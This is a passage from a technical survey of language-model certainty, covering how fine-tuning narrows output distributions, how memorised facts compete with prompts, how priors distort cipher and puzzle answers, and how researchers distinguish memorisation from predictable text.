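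Jang and colleagues also separated the effect of tuning from that of the prompt format. They kept the prompts fixed and added different amounts of the tuning update to the base model's weights:

θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

The factor α scales the fine-tuning update, so α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 makes the update a quarter larger than the developers made it. Across these three settings, the average distance from the target rose from 0.198 to 0.459 to 0.519 for Qwen2.5-7B. For OLMo-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning, it rose from 0.236 to 0.317 to 0.410. The prompts were identical throughout, so differences in format can't explain the increase.

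This effect depends on the kind of training. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with extensive further training on code and other text was slightly closer to the target distributions than the base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version was much further away (0.540). The three base models that Jang and colleagues tested weren't reliable samplers either, and all did badly on both uneven five-way distributions.

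A different reward can reverse some of the concentration. Arabi and colleagues generate a group of answers to the same prompt and score each one by

Aᵢ = 2(q(xᵢ) − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

where q(xᵢ) is the target probability of answer xᵢ and f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is how often the other answers in the group match it. If 48 of 64 coin flips are heads, each head scores −0.49 and each tail +0.52, so training makes tails more likely. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to favour a single answer, though 0.041 is still eight times too high.

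### The branching factor

In longer responses, tuning reduces the number of plausible next tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B = exp((1/N) Σₜ Hₜ)

N is the number of tokens and Hₜ is the entropy of the prediction at position t. The branching factor would be 3 for a model that always split its probability evenly among three tokens, and 1 for a model that was always certain.

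Tuning usually made the branching factor two to five times lower overall. At the start of a response the reduction could be tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to an average entropy of 0.18 nats, and any single prediction with that entropy has a top probability above 0.95. However, Yang and colleagues first cut the least likely tokens to keep only the top 90% of probability, so a token with a probability of 0.9 counted as certain. Without this cutoff, the branching factors would be higher.

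The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and tuned models. Replacing the text so far with random tokens raised it sharply, but it then fell again. A base model can therefore become near-certain late in a text, so a fair comparison with a tuned model has to use the same position in both. The difference between them can also be small. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the tuned model.

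The training stage that narrows a model's predictions most can vary between models. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3%, and preference training lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

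Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning may not matter much. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett found that tuned models leave out irrelevant material and combine information from several base-model responses into one longer answer, which largely explains the apparent drop in diversity. This can't explain Ansari's random-number results, because Ansari compared only valid answers, none better than another.

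### Did the base model already have the preference?

Fine-tuning may create a preference, or it may select and strengthen one that the base model already shows under some prompts. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) argue for selection in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They gave OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or choosing a digit, and began each reply with one of 100 openings, from "tyty ur # is" to "According to my calculations, the number is". They collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

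The base models' distributions varied widely with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, the distributions were nearly the same whatever the opening, and resembled one the base model had already produced. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed. Preference training and reinforcement learning then concentrated more probability on the main answers in that earlier distribution. The combined probability of those answers ended up about 1.43 times as high as in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.28 times for Tulu 3.

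The convergence is good evidence that tuning makes the opening matter less. The evidence for a seed is weaker, because Samanta and colleagues chose it after tuning, by picking whichever of the 100 base distributions was closest on average to the tuned ones. With so many candidates, one may be fairly close by chance. They also found that a seed from one model family matched the tuned models of another, but they chose that seed by comparing it with the tuned models too. Predicting the seed before tuning would be a stronger test, which they leave for future work.

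Ansari's results seem to show that tuning creates the preference. Only three of the 15 pairs had the same favourite number before and after tuning, and the base Gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less than its even share. But Ansari used only one prompt format for the base models, and Samanta and colleagues show that another opening can produce quite different preferences. The base Gemma might favour 17 under an untested prompt. The same caveat applies to round numbers, so "installed" here means that the habit was absent before tuning under the prompt used.

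Prompts still matter after tuning. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B assigned 15 a probability of 0.993 when Ansari prefilled "Answer: ", but without the prefill its most likely answer was 12, with a probability of 0.807.

Yang and colleagues used a tuned model to guide a base model. Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its top probability was low, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. These interventions came mostly near the beginning, and the branching factor fell. This suggests that the base model can already continue predictably once a few words have set the style. However, the method itself may have directly caused some of the fall, since the tuned model took over where the base model was least certain.

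Selection is therefore a plausible explanation for the style of a response, but it is still unclear where a particular favourite such as 17 comes from. Finding an ordinary opening that makes the base Gemma-3-4b near-certain of 17 would support selection. Showing that the base model gives 17 some probability would not be enough, because it gives some probability to every number.

### Hyperfitting

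Fine-tuning on a small set of texts can also produce near-certain predictions on unrelated text. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models for 20 passes over 2,000 passages, mostly fiction, until the training loss was almost zero. They call this hyperfitting. Even so, the models rarely recited the passages. Fewer than 2% of their outputs shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training text, although the longest match for Llama 3.1 8B was 37 tokens.

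Hyperfitting made the model more certain in general. On texts outside the hyperfitting data, Llama 3.1 8B's average top probability rose from 48.4% to 74.4%. One hyperfitted model gave "United" a probability of 92.8% after "Manchester", though neither word appeared in the 2,000 hyperfitting passages. Presumably, the model had learned the football club's name in its original training, and hyperfitting strengthened the association or removed competing continuations.

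The more certain model was worse at predicting the unseen texts. Its perplexity rose from 13.1 to 103, because it was often confident in a different word from the one the writer had used. But people judged its 256-token continuations at least as good as the originals 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6% before hyperfitting, with greedy decoding in both cases.

The fine-tuned model's top predictions depend on the order of the 2,000 passages as well as their content. When Carlsson and colleagues trained on the same passages in a different order, about 30% of the top predictions changed. An auditor who searched the fine-tuning data for the source of each near-certain token would often find nothing.

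### Sharpness and ranking

A model can become more certain without changing which token it ranks highest. Lowering the temperature does this, and some networks contain entropy neurons that have a similar effect. Before computing the logits, a language model typically rescales its final internal vector to a standard size. An entropy neuron lengthens this vector by adding to it in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. The rescaling then shrinks the rest of the vector, including the parts that determine the logits.

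Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 10. If an entropy neuron adds 10 in a direction at right angles to it, the total length becomes 14.1, and rescaling shrinks all the logit gaps to 71%. With two candidate tokens, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.96. If the neuron becomes less active, the gaps grow again and the model becomes more certain. The ranking of the tokens stays almost the same.

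Sharpening alone can't explain Ansari's results. The base Gemma-3-4b gave 5 a slightly higher probability than other answers, so sharpening its distribution would have made 5 near-certain, not 17. Tuning must also have changed the ranking, unless the different prompt formats did. Entropy neurons might still contribute to the extra certainty, but the tuning experiments measured only outputs, so they don't show whether these neurons were involved.

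### Using the base model as a test

To check whether a near-certain prediction existed before tuning, researchers can give the tuned model and its base model the same text up to the measured position and compare their top tokens and log odds. If the base model is just as certain, the cause is probably something the two models share, such as a memorised passage, a predictable phrase or a pattern in the prompt. If the base model spreads its probability widely, tuning probably added the certainty.

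Fine-tuning may make a model near-certain of an answer without adding the information behind it. Suppose a base model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.60 as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace and the tuned model gives it 0.99. The log odds have risen from 0.4 to 4.6, but the base model already preferred the right answer and may have stored the fact. If the base model had preferred "Denmark", tuning would have changed which answer ranked first, as well as how concentrated the probabilities were.

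The comparison only works with the right base model, as an early debate about "mode collapse" shows. In 2022, the forum writer janus reported in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave tokens a probability above 0.99 and strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number from 0 to 100. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. Janus compared the model with an older one, davinci, and attributed the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

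Janus later added a correction saying that text-davinci-002 had probably not been trained with RLHF. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not favour 97 on the same prompt. A commenter then pointed out that both models were built on code-davinci-002, so davinci was the wrong baseline. Experiments with published base models have since provided clearer evidence. Mistral-7B's developers describe its tuning as supervised, without RLHF, yet Jang and colleagues found that this tuning raised the model's average distance from the target distributions from 0.20 to 0.45.

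The prompt format is harder to match. A base model may not continue a chat template sensibly, while a tuned model may respond to plain text as if it were a message. Testing both models with several formats shows how much the result depends on the format. If both sets of weights are public, one can also repeat the experiment by Jang and colleagues, adding the tuning update gradually. Neither comparison is possible for the many commercial models whose developers have not released a base model.

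## What happens when memory and the prompt disagree

The tests described so far mostly remove one possible source of a prediction and check whether the prediction stays near-certain. Researchers can also make two sources conflict. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) does this with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

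"Warsaw" doesn't appear in this prompt, so a model that answers "Warsaw" must be using information in its weights. An answer of "London" means either that the false statement overrode the model's stored answer or that the model had no stored answer. Telling these cases apart also requires asking for the capital without the false statement.

### From frequent names to larger models

Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and counted how often each name appears in the Pile, Pythia's training data. Models gave the memorised capital more often when the country appeared often in the Pile, and when the false city in the prompt had a common name. They were more likely to repeat Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, from a false prompt than Beijing. Larger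 models gave more memorised answers, starting with the most frequently mentioned countries.

In September 2026, *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the experiment with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. It used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other relations. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers, which would be 1 if every larger model gave more of them:

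| Relation | Prompts | Memorised answers, average over models | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |

Larger models relied more on memory in all six relations, but partly because they could recall more facts. When the prompt contained no false statement, Pythia's accuracy over all six relations rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of a single book, so their failure to give the correct author when the prompt contradicted it is not evidence of how they weigh memory against the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled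 85% or more of the capitals and official languages. For these two relations, models more often knew a fact that conflicted with the prompt, and the correlation between size and reliance on memory was weakest.

Within a model family, the rate of memorised answers also doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. Averaged over groups of countries, Pythia-2.8B gave the memorised capital about 64% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 34% and Pythia-12B 44%.

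The effect of a country's frequency clearly reappeared in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital for 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% of those about the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 11% and 9%. *Memory vs. Context?* suggests that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the paper's frequency measure, taken from general word counts, doesn't match Qwen's training data. A third possibility applies to Qwen3-14B, which gave almost no memorised answers for any group of countries, so frequency could make little difference.

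### Filler, repetition and wording

Changes to the prompt that have nothing to do with Poland or London can reverse the outcome. When *Memory vs. Context?* inserted about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. When the same prose came before the false statement, the share was 41%. Simple copying through induction heads does not easily explain this, because it should favour the false city most when the city appears just before the question.

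The filler did not have the same effect in other models. It raised the share of false answers by 23 percentage points in one Ministral-3 model but lowered it by 39 points in another and by 28 points in Qwen3-4B.

Repetition had a more consistent effect, though this was tested only on the Pythia models. Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought the share of false answers to between 85% and 97% at every model size.

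In another variant, the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is *not* London. Pythia-12B then chose the false city over the true one in 9% of cases, down from 51%. Pythia-160M did so in 97% of cases, up from 96%, so the smallest model apparently chose the city in the prompt regardless of what the sentence meant.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the false statement in place, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0% of 2,000 prompts in the "Q: … A:" format. The share rose to 71% when "The capital of Poland is" replaced the question, and to 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points. The abstract of *Memory vs. Context?* gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but that figure probably comes from a separate comparison limited to Pythia models, while the 95-point difference comes from the test of all 31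 models.

All the models received plain text, without the chat templates that tuned models normally see, so Qwen3-14B might behave differently in a chat.

### What the contest measures

The conflict test measures how strongly memory influences a prediction relative to the prompt, under one wording. It doesn't show where a prediction comes from when there is no conflict, because the false statement adds a competing answer that wasn't there before.

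Suppose "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.99 after "The capital of Poland is", and "London" has the remaining 0.01. The logit of "Warsaw" is then 4.6 higher than that of "London". If a false statement adds 8 to the logit of "London" and leaves that of "Warsaw" unchanged, the probability of "Warsaw" falls to 0.03. The stored fact contributes as much as before, but "London" now has the higher logit. Qwen3-14B's results are consistent with this explanation, since a model with no stored capitals could not have gone from 0% to 95% memorised answers after a change of wording.

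If a model gives the true answer despite a contradiction in the prompt, that is better evidence, because something favours the answer strongly enough to overcome the contradiction. But that something may not be a stored fact. Luxembourg and Singapore share their names with their capitals, so a model can get these capitals right by copying the country's name from the question.

### The logit lens

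To see how the contest develops inside the network, researchers use the logit lens. At each token position the model keeps a vector, to which every layer adds the outputs of its attention module (a) and its MLP (m):

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

After the last layer, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix, W, to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same final step to the vector of an earlier layer:

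logits at layer l = rescaled(xₗ) · W

One can then track the gap between "London" and "Warsaw" layer by layer at the position where the answer will appear. In every model family that *Memory vs. Context?* examined, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

The method assumes that earlier layers represent tokens in the same way as the last one, which may be false. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers. About half of the final logit values appeared in the last layer. The model may really select between the answers that late, or the earlier layers may represent them in a form that the method can't read.

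### Do "factual" heads promote the fact?

Since the final vector is a sum, the same matrix can also translate the contribution of a single attention head into logits. A head's effect on the contest is then

Δ = contribution to the false answer's logit − contribution to the true answer's logit

A head with a negative Δ helps the true answer. But a Δ of −2 may mean the head adds 2 to "Warsaw" or that it subtracts 2 from "London", and researchers have disagreed about which happens.

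Yu and colleagues found a head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B that promoted the memorised capital, and called it a memory head. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 86% and the share of memorised ones fell from 43% to 4%. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so these changes exaggerate how much the model normally relies on the head. Strengthening the head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%. The head mainly promoted geographical words, and the same intervention failed on a dataset that also covered other subjects, so the head does not control the choice between memory and prompt in general.

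In 2024, Ortu and colleagues proposed that heads of this kind work by suppressing the false answer. They used prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". McDougall and colleagues had studied one of the same heads in GPT-2 and concluded that it suppresses copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the "factual" heads suppress only false answers or copying in general. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying would give the right answer, and strengthened these heads. If the heads suppressed only false answers, this should have done little harm. But GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia-6.9B also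 fell below 70% at the higher setting, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppress copying in general, at least in these two models.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the heads help the true answer by lowering the logit of the copied one. When they strengthened the heads in GPT-2, the model repeated the false statement on only 175 of 4,329 questions, but on about 1,400 it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing "Google" raises the probability of "Apple" only if "Apple" was already the next strongest candidate.

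Even the true answers in these experiments didn't always come from memory. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues found that, with the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall was probably copying from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B showed a much smaller difference, which suggests that it recalled more of the facts.

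The heads are also harder to find in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The important heads can also vary with the subject. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the copied answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language.

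Rewording the prompt can affect the answer as much as intervening on the attention heads. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered Ortu's prompts, and GPT-2 gave the true answer to 5% of those that remained. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, the share rose to 50%. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the size of the difference suggests that the original format mostly tested whether GPT-2 would finish the repeated sentence the same way as before.

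### When a familiar continuation wins

In the cases so far, the prompt contained a false statement and the model had memorised the right answer. In other cases, the prompt determines the right answer but the model produces a more familiar one.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, studied this with simple ciphers. Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so anyone who knows the rule can decode any message, however strange. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words.

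McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a decoded message fits the coded one. The second, the prior, is how probable the message is as text in general. With perfect decoding, every wrong message would have a fit of zero, and the prior would make no difference. But if decoding is slightly unreliable, several messages remain possible and the prior helps choose between them. Suppose the correct word, "chanted", fits the coded letters 20 times as well as "changed", but "changed" is 1,000 times as probable in that sentence. The odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of "changed", a probability of 0.98.

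Researchers took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with a grammatical but less likely one, and encoded the result. GPT-4 decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" as "their names were changed for security reasons". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

This result could come from a memorised phrase overriding the prompt, but general predictability explains it equally well, because most people would also expect "changed" here. To test for memorisation, researchers would need to alter a quotation the model has memorised and make an equally surprising change to a comparable sentence it has never seen. If the model restored the original word more often in the quotation, that would be evidence of memorisation.

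Accuracy depends on how familiar the task is, as well as how familiar the answer is. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the Caesar-cipher messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, but less than 3% with any other shift. A model that applied the decoding rule would have done about equally well on all shifts.

### Correct letters, wrong word

In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 may have decoded the letters wrongly. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) describe an error that occurred after the letters had been decoded correctly. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm", with a shift of 1, letter by letter. The model wrote the correct letters, i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then gave the answer as "infield" instead of "infidel". The error came at the first token of the word, where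 the model chose "in" although the correct spelling starts with the token "inf".

To find out which layers the prior affects, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to guess the answer before it had seen any coded text. They then used the logit lens to compare these guesses with the model's predictions at each layer during the real task. In most layers, the predictions correlated significantly with the guesses for either nearly all questions or almost none, so the prior seems to affect some layers much more than others.

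They also tried to reduce its influence on three tasks: decoding, counting a row of identical letters, and forming acronyms. One method added the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other fine-tuned a single layer and tested the model on answers that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data:

| Task | Original accuracy | With the instruction | One layer fine-tuned |
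|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The instruction does not explain how to count or form an acronym, so the gains on those tasks suggest that the model could already do them to some extent. The fine-tuning results are less clear, because several thousand examples may also have taught the model the task itself. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains on two tasks where no answer is especially familiar, including three-digit multiplication. This supports their view that fine-tuning mainly weakened the prior.

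### Famous puzzles with one detail changed

Altered puzzles come closer to testing memorisation, since the originals and their solutions are widely available online. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often reproducing a solution that no longer applied.

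An altered puzzle may be hard for a model whether or not it has memorised the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by altering 97 famous puzzles to make them trivially easy. One of the originals describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer becomes yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

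Models that did well on the originals often failed on these easy versions and reused steps from the harder solution. Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, including models that reason at length before answering. The models could therefore handle the logic, and the resemblance to the famous puzzles must have caused some of the errors.

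That resemblance could lead the model to recall the solution to the particular puzzle, or the style of the question could suggest that there is a trick. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured recall directly. They took 30 riddles, such as the one about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

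Nine models, none using extended reasoning, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. 100 human participants answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly, so the altered riddles were not hard in themselves. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved looking for a trick. This alone doesn't show memorisation, because riddles usually have a trick and their style could be enough to suggest one.

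Fascendini and colleagues therefore gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered riddle. That increase would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to 43%. This is good evidence that memory of particular riddles contributes to the errors, though the effect is small enough that the riddle-like style may also contribute substantially.

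The models also differed in how far memory decided their answers:

| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Originals correct | Altered versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same share of riddles, but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. A model can therefore memorise a text and still respond correctly when the prompt differs from it. All these puzzle studies scored written answers rather than token probabilities, so they don't show how many of the wrong answers were near-certain.

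## Tests that use unseen text, retrained models and swapped prefixes

To tell memorised text from merely predictable text, researchers need to estimate how predictable the text is in general. They can do this by training a model without the text, measuring how well the original model predicts the same suffix after other prefixes, or giving the original model similar text it has never seen.

### Training with and without a text

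Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed a measure called counterfactual memorisation in 2023. It compares models whose training data included a text with models whose data did not. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, restate it in this form:

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[L(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′]

S and S′ are random samples of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and L measures how well that model predicts the text x. E is an average over many samples and training runs. If L is the log probability of the suffix, the score is the data's effect, as described earlier, averaged over those samples and runs. A score near zero means the suffix was predictable anyway.

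The score describes the average model that a training procedure produces, so a particular model may have memorised more or less of the text. The larger problem is the amount of computation required. Tiwari and colleagues tested 50 prefix–suffix pairs on a small model with 124 million parameters. For each random seed, they had to train it once on the full data and once without each pair, or 51 times in total. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and each run took the equivalent of eight days on one H100 graphics processor. That model could complete 151,598 of the training sequences they tried. Retraining it once for each of these sequences would take about 1.2 million processor-days.

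Researchers can test many texts with the same models by training each model on a random sample of the data, since each model serves as the "without" case for every text its sample left out. But this still requires training many models from scratch, which nobody does with a commercial model.

### Completing text after its removal

Liu and colleagues took a cheaper route. They deleted all the sequences at once and trained one new model. Each sequence was 50 tokens long, and the original model had reproduced the second half exactly from the first. The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which also deleted any stretch of training text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

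| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training tokens deleted | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The 40% may reflect near-copies in the training data rather than models reciting text they have never seen. Liu and colleagues searched the data for near-copies of six sequences that had survived the filters and found some for all six. One sequence was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which also appeared with different punctuation and capital letters. Another was an advertisement for custom essays that occurred many times with different essay titles.

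After the strictest filter, most of the remaining completions followed a pattern, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or the abbreviations of US states in order. One exception was a list of the first American presidents with their years in office. Those years don't follow a pattern, so the model had probably learned them from texts that worded them differently. In that case it recalled the facts rather than a memorised passage.

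Cooper and colleagues argue that such results do not prove that verbatim completion is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They count a text as a member of the training data if the data contains an exact copy or a near-copy. By this definition, a model that recites the Sixth Amendment after the exact copies are removed from its training data has still memorised it. This explains most of the 40%, but not the final 1.1%, because a five-token filter also removes most near-copies. For those cases, they argue that completing a text is evidence of memorisation only if similar unseen text is much less probable. Completing an alphabetical index is therefore not evidence of memorisation, since a model can continue an unseen one just as easily.

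The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. The only completions Liu and colleagues report are near-copies and recognisable patterns. Liu's 2025 conference slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, include a draft page describing completion as strong evidence of membership. Liu and colleagues mainly object to defining membership by shared runs of tokens. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a recent text, for instance with about half its tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then reproduced the original text exactly, although the fine-tuning data contained no long run of it.

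Anyone who retrains a model without a text must also decide which near-copies of it to delete. If near-copies stay in, the new model can learn the text from them, and the score will be too low. Deleting everything that shared five tokens with the text removed almost a third of the training data, which may make the new model worse at predicting text in general and the score too high.

### The prior-aware ratio

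Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that needs only the model under investigation. It starts from Bayes' rule for a prefix p and a suffix s:

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p)

A suffix can have a high probability after its prefix simply because P(s), its probability in general, is high. Their example is the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe", where the suffix is a common placeholder name. Dividing both sides by P(s) removes that contribution:

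P(s | p) / P(s) = P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side is the prior-aware ratio, which measures how much more probable the suffix is after its own prefix than after text in general. The right side shows that when this ratio is high, the suffix is also strong evidence for the prefix.

P(s) would be an average over every possible prefix, so Tiwari and colleagues estimate it from c prefixes q drawn at random from the training data:

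P(s) ≈ (1/c) Σᵢ P(s | qᵢ)

Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.02 after its own prefix, and 0.03, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.004 after four random ones. The average of the four is 0.01, so the name is only twice as likely after its own prefix, and the prefix contributes little. If an unusual name also had a probability of 0.02 after its own prefix but averaged 0.000002 after random ones, the ratio would be 10,000.

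Four prefixes would be far too few in practice, and Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000, in five separate trials. The estimate of P(s) is correct on average but can be badly wrong for a rare suffix. If a suffix is certain after one prefix in 100,000 and almost impossible after the others, a sample of 5,000 will miss that one prefix 95% of the time. The estimate will then be far too low and the ratio far too high.

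### How well the ratio tracks memorisation

To validate the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues compared it with counterfactual memorisation on the 50 pairs from their retraining experiment. All the suffixes were names, from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times in the training data, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score.

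Part of that correlation arises because both measures subtract a baseline from the same quantity, ln P(s | p) in the original model. The two baselines differ, but if this quantity and the baselines were independent and had equal variance, the shared term alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the ratio for ranking sequences, not as a replacement for the counterfactual score.

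They then applied it to OPT and Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. A sequence had to pass two thresholds. The first was a minimum P(s | p) of 0.01 for four-token names and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes, so the predictions didn't have to be near-certain. The second was a minimum ratio, equal to the average for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second, and the share was highest for four-token names. Even among sequences that occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed.

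There are two reasons to treat these percentages with caution. The second half of a stock phrase depends heavily on the first half, so the phrases may be a demanding standard of comparison. The figures for 50-token suffixes also rest on few cases, because only 4 to 29 OPT sequences counted as memorised, depending on the minimum ratio.

The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. "Saginaw Bay" has a score of 2.9 after a passage ending "and is a tributary to". If it passed the first threshold, its probability after that passage was at least 0.01. Its average probability after random text would then have to be at least 0.003, which is implausibly high for the name of a bay in Michigan. The scores may be on another scale, such as an average per token.

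### A high ratio without memorisation

A more basic weakness is that copied and computed answers also depend on their prefixes. If a model gives "391" a probability of 0.99 after "17 × 23 =" and an average of 0.000001 after random text, the ratio is 990,000, but the model may have done the multiplication without having seen it in training.

Some completions that survived deletion in Liu and colleagues' experiment show the same problem. Many came from a website that prints each presentation's title twice, first after "Presentation on theme" and again after "Presentation transcript". The new model completed one about helping children with numeracy, although no run of ten tokens from it remained in the training data. The model could have learned the layout from other pages and copied the title from the prompt. Nobody has published the ratio for this case, but it would be enormous, because the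 title is almost certain after that prefix and very unlikely elsewhere.

Retraining handles both examples correctly, since a model that never saw the text would still copy the title or calculate the product. The ratio can't do this because it changes only the prompt, not the weights. In that respect it resembles the prompt-only prediction, but it uses thousands of random passages instead of one neutral placeholder. A low ratio is good evidence that the suffix is common whatever comes before it, while a high ratio shows that something in the prefix matters, which could be a memorised opening, a word to copy, a sum or the topic.

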